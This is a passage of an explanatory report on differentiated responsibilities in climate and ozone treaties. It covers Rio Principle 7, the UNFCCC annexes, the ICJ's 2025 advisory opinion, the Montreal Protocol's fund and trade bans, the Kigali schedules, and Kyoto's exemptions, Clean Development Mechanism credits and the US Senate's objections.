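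"Responsibility" can mean blame, as when a driver is responsible for a crash, or a task that falls to someone, as when a doctor is responsible for a ward. Developing countries could read Principle 7 as an admission that rich countries had caused most of the damage and owed something for it, while rich countries could read it as an offer to lead. The wording allows both readings because it refers to different contributions to the damage but gives no dates and doesn't mention compensation.

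According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), every country except the United States had agreed not to reopen the declaration because its balance was so delicate. The Americans knew that nobody would support them, so they recorded their own interpretation in a written statement at the last full session. They accepted that developed countries had a special leadership role because of their industrial development, experience, wealth and technical skill, but did not mention the damage they had done. They rejected any interpretation that implied American obligations or liabilities, or "any diminution in the responsibilities of developing countries". They also opposed the right to development in Principle 3 and insisted that trade measures could sometimes be a proper way to protect the environment, as the EU now argues about its border fee.

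An interpretive statement leaves the text unchanged but records how one government understands it, so that nobody can later treat that government's silence as agreement. The United States could therefore join the consensus without conceding liability, and developing countries kept the sentence they wanted. If the negotiators had had to settle whether the sentence described a debt or an offer of leadership, one side would probably have refused to agree. But the compromise only postponed the argument, which came back whenever governments had to decide how much each should do.

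### Why past emissions and present wealth give different answers

Principle 7 contains two grounds for treating countries differently, their past contribution to the harm and their present capacity to act. Both support giving the United States greater responsibility, since it has emitted the most and is very rich, but they conflict in Ukraine's case.

Soviet planners built many coal-fired power stations and steelworks in Ukraine. The country has released between 1 and 2% of the world's cumulative fossil carbon dioxide, though it has about 0.5% of the world's people. Yet its income per person, roughly $5,000 a year, is less than half of China's. If countries split a $1 trillion bill by cumulative emissions, Ukraine would owe at least $10 billion, or around 5% of its national income, compared with less than $2 billion if they split it by national income.

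The ground for payment also affects how the parties deal with each other. A country that pays for damage it caused is settling a debt and has little right to tell the recipient how to spend the money, whereas a country that pays because it is rich can more easily attach conditions. This is partly why developing countries have insisted that payment be based on damage, even where basing it on wealth would bring them just as much money. The distinction is also relevant to the claim about motive, since Indira Gandhi complained at Stockholm that donors had used aid to serve their own power.

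### How the climate convention divides the work

Under Article 3.1 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, parties should protect the climate on the basis of equity and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should accordingly take the lead. The article explicitly refers to countries' capabilities but not to their different contributions to climate change. Only the convention's preamble, which creates no duties, notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions.

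Lavanya Rajamani, an international lawyer at Oxford, attributes the difference to negotiators' closer scrutiny of a binding treaty. In *Untangling the Gordian knot* (2026), she describes several amendments to Article 3 that the United States proposed to stop anyone from reading the principle as a binding rule and to confine it to this one treaty. In the finished article, the parties "shall be guided" by the principles that follow, which is weaker than a duty to obey them.

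The firmer differences are in Article 4. Article 4.1 requires every party to compile an inventory of its emissions, adopt a programme of climate measures and report on both. Article 4.2 applies only to the industrialised countries in Annex I, which must also adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning them to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol later gave most of these countries numerical targets. A shorter list, Annex II, names the countries that must also pay to help others. It leaves out Ukraine and the other former communist countries in Annex I, so the drafters partly separated the duty to cut emissions from the ability to help others. They had no formula for either list. Rajamani explains that countries identified themselves as developed, and that Annex I roughly matched the membership of the OECD, a group of industrialised economies, with the former communist countries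 added.

The convention uses three forms of differentiation, and later treaties have combined them in various ways.

| Form | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Different core duties | Limit emissions, aiming at 1990 levels (Annex I) | Adopt a programme, with no set level of emissions |
| Different timing | First report within six months of joining (Annex I) | First report within three years of joining or of money becoming available; the poorest choose their own date |
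| Assistance | Provide money and technology (Annex II) | No duty to pay |

An exemption from a core duty takes effect immediately and requires no action by other countries. Extra time also requires nothing from them, but when it expires, the country must meet the same duty as everyone else. Assistance helps only to the extent that donors deliver it. An exemption can also outlast the conditions that justified it, because the convention does not allow the other parties to move a country onto Annex I without its approval.

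### Article 4.7 and the link to support

Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" developed countries carrying out their own commitments to provide money and technology. The article also recognises economic development and ending poverty as the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries.

Suppose a government plans to replace coal boilers in its factories, and donors agree to cover the extra cost but send only half the money. On a strict reading of Article 4.7, the government has to replace only as many boilers as the money covers. On a looser reading, the article only describes what tends to happen when poor governments lack funds, and the duty remains. The wording gives some support to each reading. "Depend" suggests a condition, but the drafters wrote "will" rather than the "shall" they generally used to impose a duty.

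The strict reading strongly protects developing countries against the loss claim, since they would not have to pay for climate measures out of money meant for growth. It is also a rough test of motive, because rich countries that sincerely wanted poorer ones to cut emissions would have good reason to pay for the cuts. In 1992, though, the condition applied to little more than inventories, reports and general programmes, so a developing country that withheld these put little pressure on anyone.

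No institution decides whether the support has been sufficient, so each side can cite the other's failure as a reason to wait. Developing countries still insist on the link between support and action. Third World Network reports that several of them defended the Rio principle at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025 and, in the same speeches, called on developed countries to deliver "means of implementation", the UN's term for money, technology and training.

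### What the International Court of Justice made of the principle

Urged by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in March 2023 what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what follows if they fail. The Court replied on 23 July 2025 in the *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), it was the Court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion.

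The judges accepted both grounds for differentiation. They described the principle as a way to share the burdens of climate action equitably, based on each state's "historical and current contributions" to cumulative emissions and its present capabilities and circumstances. This settled a question that negotiators had avoided for three decades. Rajamani welcomes the result but finds no compelling evidence in the treaties that their parties had agreed to it. Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement refers to historical emissions. A decision from the 2010 conference in Cancún does mention "historical responsibility", but only because the Mexican chair drafted the text and presented it at the last minute on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The Court did not cite that decision. Rajamani advised Vanuatu in the case, so her doubts about the textual basis deserve some weight.

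The Court was closer to the rich countries' position on whether a country's category can change. The Paris Agreement had added the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to the principle. China and India held that the addition made no real difference, while the United States thought it made the categories flexible. The Court concluded that a state's status as developed or developing is "not static" and depends on its current circumstances. It described a spectrum from the most developed states to the least developed. In between are states that have advanced considerably since 1992, some of which now have high emissions and the means to reduce them.

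Judge Xue Hanqin of China objected in a separate opinion. She counted 40 developed states, 44 least developed ones and 110 in the middle. She argued that without credible criteria, this middle group had no basis in the treaties. Rajamani agrees that the criteria are missing, but points out that the treaties never had criteria for the other groups either.

The Court left the old lists in place. Annex I countries still have additional duties under the convention, and Singapore, which is richer per person than Germany, does not. But by the Court's reasoning, Singapore should do more than a poor country such as Chad, even though neither is in Annex I.

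The judges reached a similar result through customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states consistently follow them and regard them as law. Custom requires every state to guard against significant environmental harm with "all the means at its disposal". This is a duty of effort, so a state can comply even if the harm still occurs. The effort required depends on a state's wealth, technology and institutions, and it increases as the state develops. A government that can't afford the science needed to understand a risk may not be at fault for failing to prevent it. However, limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt any state from the duty altogether, which makes a broad reading of Article 4.7 harder to defend. Judges Dalveer Bhandari of India and Sarah Cleveland of the United States warned in a joint declaration that differentiation is no "get-out-of-jail card".

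This flexible duty is a fourth form of differentiation. The same rule applies to every state but requires more from those that can do more. It needs no list of countries, so nobody has to negotiate when a country should leave it. But a state can't know exactly what it owes until someone judges its conduct. Rajamani also notes that when the Court applied the principle to this customary duty, it discussed capacity at length but left the role of past emissions unclear.

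### Reparation for climate damage

The United States had worried at Rio that accepting responsibility might expose it to claims for damages. The Court did find that states may owe reparation for climate harm, but under the ordinary rules that apply when a state breaks any international duty. Emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself, but a state acts unlawfully when it fails to do what its duties require, for example by not regulating its companies' emissions. Licences or subsidies for fossil fuels may form part of that failure.

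To obtain compensation, an injured state has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the unlawful conduct and its own loss. The first step is to show that climate change caused or worsened an event, which scientists can often help with. The second is to determine how much of the damage is due to a particular state, which the Court left to individual cases. The Court rejected both the argument that the link is impossible to prove because so many countries emit and the argument that courts should presume it.

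Suppose a cyclone does $1 billion of damage and scientists attribute 30% of that to warming. If a court found that one state's unlawful conduct accounted for 2% of the warming, and divided the damage in proportion, that state would owe $6 million. The Court didn't prescribe a formula, and it acknowledged that compensation may be difficult to calculate. It allowed for a lump sum in exceptional cases where the exact extent of the damage is uncertain. Restoring damaged ecosystems, rebuilding infrastructure and apologising are other possible remedies.

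A state may have very large cumulative emissions and still owe little compensation, because it owes compensation only for breaches of its legal duties. The Court declined to determine when those duties began, and states that burned coal in 1900 will argue that they broke no rule of the time. It also found that the "polluter pays" principle is not in the climate treaties and does not apply between states unless a treaty says so. Past emissions are therefore a reason to ask more of a country now, but they do not by themselves entitle other states to compensation. This only partly supports those who base the fairness claim on rich countries having caused the problem.

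### Whether the principle binds anyone

Lawyers disagree about whether common but differentiated responsibilities is a binding rule or a guide to interpreting other rules. A rich state could violate a binding rule directly by doing too little compared with poorer states, whereas a guide would only affect how courts and governments interpret duties that come from other rules.

The Court treated the principle as a guide to interpreting treaties and determining customary environmental law, and said that it "does not establish new obligations". Several judges wanted the Court to go further. Xue called it a general principle directly applicable as law, though Rajamani notes that she gave no legal reasoning for this. Julia Sebutinde of Uganda thought it should have produced additional obligations for developed countries. Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia accused his colleagues of drawing a "formalistic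 veil" over the unequal contributions of states. Rajamani thinks the Court may have left open whether the principle is itself law. The Court called the principle a manifestation of equity, which it has long treated as law, but did not draw the obvious conclusion.

The view that the principle is a guide has the better support, because it fits both the Court's words and the convention's phrase "shall be guided". The duties in Articles 4.1 and 4.2 bind the parties either way, as does the duty of Annex II countries to pay, so the distinction would matter most where no such duty exists. The Court discussed the principle as part of environmental law, so governments negotiating about something else, such as the pace of AI development, could not assume that it applied. They would have to write the differences in responsibility into their agreement.

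The ICJ describes its advisory opinions as "only advisory and not binding", and there is no losing side that has to comply. The Swiss government points out that the opinion does not directly bind states, but the law it interprets does. A government that ignores the Court's reading of the convention therefore risks breaking the convention. Customary law would still bind a government that left the treaties, which is relevant to the United States because President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the convention in January 2026.

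Other courts tend to take such opinions seriously. *Introductory remarks by Freya Baetens* discusses a special chamber of the UN's tribunal for the law of the sea, which held that findings in an advisory opinion carry no less weight than those in a judgment. In 2021 the chamber relied on the Court's earlier opinion about the Chagos Islands to treat them as belonging to Mauritius, though Britain had refused to accept that opinion.

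Compensation is harder to get. The ICJ can decide a case between two states only if both have accepted its authority, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. National courts are more accessible, and Rajamani says litigants are already using the opinion there. Her example is a 2026 Dutch case in which Greenpeace and eight people from Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands, sued the Dutch state over its climate policy.

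## Delaying duties and paying for them under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which countries have stopped making nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to pay those countries' compliance costs. Supporters of common but differentiated responsibilities cite this treaty more than any other as proof that the principle can work.

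The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The main threat to it was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. High in the atmosphere, CFCs break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone, and the extra radiation causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1987 developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of the CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). Developing countries could therefore complain, as they did about coal, that rich countries had already benefited from cheap refrigeration and now wanted to restrict it for others.

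### The consumption test and the ten-year delay

The original protocol required industrialised members to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. *Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, allowed a developing country to delay its own cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. The country could increase its use in the meantime, as long as it stayed below that limit. For China, with 1.1 billion people, the limit was about 330,000 tonnes a year, roughly 30% of world use in 1986.

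When the ten years ended, a country had to make its cuts from its average consumption in 1995–97 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. This gave governments a reason to let consumption rise in those years, because a higher average could mean a higher starting point.

The test could exclude a country that called itself developing. Under the treaty's first scale of payments, agreed in 1990, Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were donors, and Singapore's share was $69,041 a year. But a country that met the test at any time before 1999 kept its status however rich it became. Singapore and South Korea qualified during the 1990s and still count as Article 5 countries.

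### Why China and India stayed out

The extra time attracted few of the developing world's major CFC users. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, reports that only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined by 1989. China and India already made their own CFCs, and one forecast predicted that together they would use a third of the world's total by 2008.

China's ministries disagreed about joining the Montreal Protocol. Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* and found that the chemical industry ministry feared imported substitutes would close newly opened factories. The planning commission thought the treaty would slow growth. The ministry in charge of refrigerator makers wanted to join, because members would refuse Chinese refrigerators containing CFCs if China did not join. The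 ministries eventually agreed to stay out until the treaty guaranteed money and technology, and in 1989 China proposed an international fund.

India joined China in demanding that the countries that had damaged the ozone layer pay for the remedy. It also feared depending on foreign companies for chemicals it could not make, which Pfluger describes as a fear of "green imperialism". About two-thirds of India's CFC users were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find, let alone convert.

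The suspicion about motives had some basis. DeSombre writes that American CFC makers came to support an international treaty because they expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. Companies developing substitutes also stood to gain customers abroad, and many of the new chemicals sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs.

### The London bargain

Members met in London in June 1990 to strengthen the treaty, and 42 states that had not joined also sent delegates. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records one delegate's complaint that rich countries wrote laws to stop exports of ozone-destroying technology but said they could not guarantee transfers of safe technology. Others argued that protecting the environment should not let a few companies make exorbitant profits.

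The meeting created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for 1991–93 and up to $80 million more if other countries joined. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the extra money was for China and India. Britain likewise pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese counterpart promised to recommend the new text at home.

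China announced in June 1991 that it would join, and members raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Britain's parliament. India followed in 1992.

The fund's rules dealt with several old complaints about aid. In *Annex II* (1990), from the Ozone Secretariat, donors promised money on top of their other aid. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries decides how to spend it. Any vote needs two-thirds overall and a majority in each group, so donors cannot outvote the recipients as they can at the World Bank.

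The amendment also stated that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" money and technology, wording that the climate convention's drafters largely repeated two years later. The ozone treaty also lets a country notify the secretariat if it has taken every practicable step but still can't comply because the support was inadequate. The members must then consider its case at their next meeting, and until they do, nobody may start proceedings against it for breaking the rules. The members therefore have to decide whether the support was sufficient, a question the climate convention leaves open.

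The United States opposed the fund at first because it feared setting a precedent. The amendment therefore states that the arrangement is without prejudice to any future deal on other environmental problems.

### What the fund pays a factory

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs a country incurs by giving up the controlled chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists categories including new equipment, patents, retraining, early closure and, for a limited period, higher running costs. The committee subtracts any savings that result from the change.

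Suppose a factory uses 80 tonnes of CFCs a year to make 100,000 refrigerators, and the fund agrees to cover one year of extra running costs. The figures are invented, but the calculation follows the fund's method.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment for filling and insulating refrigerators | $900,000 |
| Retraining, testing and patent fees | $100,000 |
| Dearer chemicals, at $2 per refrigerator for one year | $200,000 |
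| Machinery the factory was about to replace anyway | −$150,000 |
| Energy saved in the first year | −$50,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,000,000 |

This comes to $12.50 for each kilogram of CFCs the factory stops using, just under the $13.76 ceiling the committee set for home refrigerators in the 1990s. The fund also does not cover any share of a factory owned by a company from a rich country. If a Japanese firm owned 30% of this one, the grant would be $700,000. From the second year on, the owner or the customers would pay for the more expensive chemicals.

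Countries had to negotiate the "agreed" costs that the fund would cover. India asked for $250 million to close its CFC production, which was in the hands of four companies. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reported that the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million and that India, after four years of argument, accepted $82 million over ten years. India may have asked for too much, but it accepted less than half of the World Bank's estimate, so the fund may not have covered the whole loss. In written answers published by the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of India's parliament, the environment minister Maneka Gandhi said that joining would cost the government itself nothing, though manufacturers and users might have to pay something.

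### The ban on trade with outsiders

Countries that stayed out of the treaty lost trade with those that joined. From January 1990, members could not import the main CFCs or halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-members. From 1993 they could not sell those chemicals to non-members either. They also agreed to ban refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods containing the chemicals if they came from non-members. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs during manufacture, and dropped the idea because the traces were too hard to detect.

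A country with no CFC factories had to join if it wanted to be sure of a supply. DeSombre doubts that the trade ban could have moved China and India, since they could make their own CFCs and might have formed a separate trading bloc with other outsiders. This argument is less convincing for China, which still imported 40% of its CFCs in 1991, according to Zhao and Ortolano, and wanted to export refrigerators. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits the treaty's success partly to credible sanctions, while Pfluger thinks money was the main reason China and India joined.

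The order of events supports Pfluger. The original treaty already included both the delay and the ban, yet China and India refused to join until there was a fund. Seventeen countries joined in the year after London. But the ban also became stricter in that period, so the money may not have been enough without the stricter ban.

The ban was harsher than the EU's carbon border fee, since it excluded foreign goods altogether. But it was easier to defend because members had agreed on it together, had offered to pay for compliance, and could let an outsider trade normally if it showed it was following the rules.

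### Phase-out dates and results

Scientists soon showed that halving CFC use would not save the ozone layer, so members brought the deadlines forward several times. The treaty lets them do this by a vote that binds even those who voted against it, though since 1990 the vote has also required a majority among developing countries. Rich countries tightened their own deadlines most, so some of the gaps in the table are longer than ten years.

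| Chemical | Main uses | Developed countries stop by | Developing countries stop by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | End of 1993 | 2010 |
| CFCs | Refrigeration, foam, aerosols | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Solvent | End of 1995 | 2015 |
| Methyl bromide | Pesticide | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | Temporary substitutes for CFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

The dates allow small exceptions, for example for medical uses and for servicing old equipment.

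At the latest meeting of members, in Kigali in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat put the reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. The treaty's scientific advisers expected in their 2022 assessment that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

Donors have paid more than $4 billion into the fund since 1991. In an older count, the Multilateral Fund Secretariat listed $2.9 billion of projects to eliminate 460,000 tonnes of chemicals, or about $6 a kilogram. By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and completed 86% of them, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the fund puts its cost of preventing emissions at 7 US cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is very low, but it leaves out what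 companies and consumers paid themselves.

### Smuggling, double-dealing and the CFC-11 emissions

The two-speed schedule kept CFCs legal in developing countries after 1995, and smugglers brought them into rich countries to avoid high taxes. DeSombre reports that in some American ports in the 1990s, only narcotics smuggling was worth more. She expected CFC smuggling to decline as old car air conditioners wore out, and thought there would have been no treaty without the delay for developing countries.

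A country could exploit the delay by building a factory during its extra years and later asking the fund to pay for closing it. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The committee then required countries seeking money for a plant to show that national consumption was falling, and it refused to pay for plants built after August 1995. Extra time could also harm the countries that received it. In 1997 African governments complained that they were becoming a market for used refrigerators that needed chemicals the rest of the world was abandoning.

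The most serious known violation came after the deadline. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from islands in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Makers of insulating foam had probably been using illegally produced CFC-11 because it was cheap. China had accepted $150 million from the fund in 1999 to close its CFC production.

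The Chinese government tightened its inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. This recovery was possible only because researchers outside China had instruments in the right place. A large gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, an extremely strong greenhouse gas, is still unexplained. At the November 2026 meeting, members encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily but could not agree on new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

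### Four schedules in the Kigali amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but warm the climate. In October 2016 members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs as well. That could prevent up to half a degree of warming, according to *Montreal Protocol Birthday Talks End on Upbeat Note*, from the American environmental group NRDC. IGSD's *Progress in Paris to Phase Down Super Greenhouse Pollutants* reported that India had asked in 2014 for separate schedules for developed and developing countries, and the final deal had four schedules.

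| Group | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Dividing developing countries into two groups let negotiators ask more of China without waiting for India, but the division did not follow any consistent standard of fairness. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which were listed as donors in 1990, are now among the countries with the most time to comply. Their hot climate and the political need for their agreement explain this better than poverty does.

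The Kigali Amendment also kept the old weakness in the baseline. Cuts for India's group are measured from a figure that includes the group's average HFC use in 2024–26, so its members have a reason to use more HFCs in those years.

The fund now pays for HFC cuts as well. Kaur reports in *Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund* that members agreed on a record $965 million for 2024–26. For 2027–29 they agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new and the rest is unspent money from earlier years. A shortage of cash is evidently not slowing projects at present, but the fall in new contributions could matter when the larger HFC cuts begin.

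### Why it worked for ozone

Few companies made CFCs, so governments and inspectors knew which ones to check. The industry was also small. American companies sold about $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, whereas fossil fuels still supply around four-fifths of the world's energy. Rich countries could afford to cover every developing country's incremental cost of giving up CFCs, but the same offer for coal, oil and gas would be far more expensive.

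DeSombre shows that substitutes were not already available, although people often say they were. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for most of them at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. Within two years, it and other companies were announcing competitively priced alternatives for some uses. The prospect of a worldwide ban created a market that made the research worth paying for. Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty, though nobody could have been sure in 1987 that chemists would find them so quickly.

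The extra time was also limited, so donors knew that the countries they were paying would eventually have to stop using the same chemicals. Poorer countries could see rich ones stopping well before them. By the tests used for motive, the donors did much better than governments that ended loans for gas abroad while licensing new fields at home. However, some companies profited from substitutes, which still supports the suspicion of self-interest.

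The arrangement changed what Indian officials argued about. Before the London meeting, they objected to the treaty itself and feared depending on foreign suppliers. Afterwards, they argued mainly over how much money India would get and when the cuts would start. There is little evidence that they came to trust rich countries' motives, but India joined anyway because it could check whether the money had arrived.

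## Exempting countries by list under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first treaty to set binding limits on national greenhouse gas emissions. It set targets for the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the climate convention and exempted all others. The Montreal Protocol had given developing countries a date by which they had to stop making CFCs, but Kyoto set no date or income level at which their exemption would end.

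### The Berlin Mandate

The exemption dates from the first conference of the convention's members, in Berlin in the spring of 1995. Until then, Annex I countries had only aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The members decided this was not enough and began negotiating a stronger agreement, on terms known as the Berlin Mandate. The new agreement would set numerical limits for Annex I countries and "not introduce any new commitments" for the rest. Morrissey (1996) reprints the mandate in *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for the US Congress.

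The members gave three reasons for this. Rich countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and those countries' share of emissions would have to grow to meet their needs. All three were true in 1995, but the last also gave reason to expect that the exemption would one day have to end. As Morrissey reports, critics complained in 1996 that developing countries still had no route into Annex I as their economies grew. Timothy Wirth, the American official in charge of climate policy, wanted developing countries to move towards what he called "graduation to compliance".

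### What countries agreed at Kyoto

The Kyoto targets applied to average emissions in 2008–12, mostly compared with 1990. *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), from IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin, lists cuts of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan. Russia had to stay at its 1990 level, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8% and Iceland by 10%. Together the targets amounted to a 5.2% cut.

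Each Annex I country received an emissions allowance for the five years. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised an 8% cut could emit an average of 92 million tonnes a year, or 460 million in total. If it needed more, it could buy part of another Annex I country's allowance. Russia had plenty to sell because its emissions had already fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed. Samoa's delegate warned that such sales could allow large-scale evasion.

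Disagreement over emissions trading nearly caused the talks to fail on the last night. India wanted countries to agree first on a fair way to share the right to emit, much as Agarwal and Narain had proposed in 1991. In the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary, China called equitable rules "a matter of human rights". The United States replied that India's amendment would make trading unworkable, and the chair, Raúl Estrada Oyuela of Argentina, postponed the trading rules to a later conference.

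A draft article would have let developing countries volunteer for targets, and the American delegation said those that did could gain money and technology through emissions trading. Most developing countries rejected even voluntary targets because they associated emissions with economic progress, and the final treaty left the article out. Brazil proposed basing each country's target on how much it had contributed to warming, and the conference sent this proposal to its scientific advisers.

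Brazil had more success with a proposed fund for clean development, financed by penalties on rich countries that missed their targets. In private talks led by Brazil and the United States, negotiators replaced the penalties with a market in which rich countries could pay for projects in developing countries and count the resulting cuts towards their own targets. Brazil defended a rule allowing credits for cuts made from 2000 onwards, which it said provided "an incentive for an early start".

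### How a wind farm earned credits

This market was the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Suppose a company wants to build a wind farm in India that would supply 110,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year.

1. The company estimates a baseline, meaning the emissions that would occur without the project. If the local grid emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the baseline is 99,000 tonnes a year.
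2. It then has to show that the project is "additional", which usually means that the wind farm would not be profitable enough to build without income from credits. An outside auditor checks the claim, the Indian government approves the project, and the CDM's board registers it.
3. Once the turbines are running, an auditor checks how much electricity they supply. The board issues one credit for each tonne saved, or 99,000 credits, and keeps 2% of them to help vulnerable countries adapt to warming.
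4. The company sells the remaining 97,020 credits to a German power company at €10 each, for about €970,000. The German company can now emit 97,020 tonnes more than its own permits allow.

A genuine credit moves a cut to where it is cheaper but doesn't reduce the world total, because it lets Germany emit more. If the Indian company would have built the wind farm anyway, world emissions go up by the extra amount Germany is allowed to emit. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the credits, and both the seller and the buyer benefit from overstating the cut. The seller also chooses and pays the auditor.

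Later studies found that many credits did not represent real cuts. Martin Cames and colleagues reviewed the main project types for the European Commission in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016). They judged that 85% of the projects they covered were unlikely to have delivered additional cuts of the size claimed, and that only 2% were very likely to have done so. They based these judgements on each project type's rules and finances, not on measurements. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2021), Raphael Calel and colleagues used a stricter test. They looked for Indian wind farms that received credits even though less profitable ones had been built without credits. By that test, at least 52% of the credits approved for wind farms went to projects that companies would very probably have built anyway.

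Benedict Probst and colleagues combined earlier studies of projects that had earned almost a billion credits under the CDM and other schemes. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real emission cuts (*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, 2024).

Factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22 made the easiest profits. They produce HFC-23 as a by-product, and they earned 11,700 credits for each tonne of it they burned. Michael Wara calculated in *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007) that these credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while burning the gas would cost less than €100 million. The cuts were often real, but paying factories only their extra costs, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does, would have achieved them for a small fraction of the price. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

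The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) brought money to developing countries without limiting their emissions, but China received more than half of the credits issued by 2012 and Africa only a few per cent. The CDM also gave governments a reason to stay exempt, because a country that accepted a Kyoto target could no longer host CDM projects.

### The Senate votes 95 to 0

American senators had objected to the exemption before the Kyoto conference began. On 25 July 1997 they passed a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against, with five senators not voting. Even John Kerry, who wanted a climate treaty, voted for it.

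The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) set two conditions for signing any climate agreement. The agreement must not seriously harm the American economy, and if it set new limits for Annex I countries, it must also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries within the same period. The senators argued that exempting developing countries would weaken the treaty, because their emissions were growing fast and might overtake those of the United States and other rich countries by 2015. They also argued that unequal treatment could harm American jobs and trade.

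At a hearing published in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel asked why the government wanted binding cuts for Americans but not for countries such as China, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. Craig Thomas of Wyoming feared that jobs would move overseas, and said that developing countries such as China, Mexico, South Korea, Brazil and India emitted over half of all greenhouse gases. Those five produced less than a quarter of the world's fossil carbon dioxide that year, but the senators were right about the trend. Developing countries' emissions overtook those of rich countries several years before 2015.

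The senators' complaint resembled the ladder-kicking charge in reverse, since they feared that the rules would help poorer countries overtake the United States. They did not insist on equal cuts, and a promise by China to slow the growth of its emissions might have met their first condition, but they ruled out a later start for poorer countries. The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay would have failed the same test, although the Senate had approved that treaty by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. The most likely reason for the difference is cost, because giving up CFCs threatened far fewer American jobs than limiting coal and oil.

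The resolution was not legally binding, but the protocol could not be ratified without the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. In October 1997, President Clinton promised to accept no binding obligations at Kyoto unless key developing nations "meaningfully participate", in wording preserved by the Wisconsin Legislature. His administration signed the protocol in 1998. It would not submit the treaty to the Senate until developing countries also made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. In March 2001, President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in a letter to Hagel and three other senators, objecting that it exempted 80% of the world and would seriously harm the American economy.

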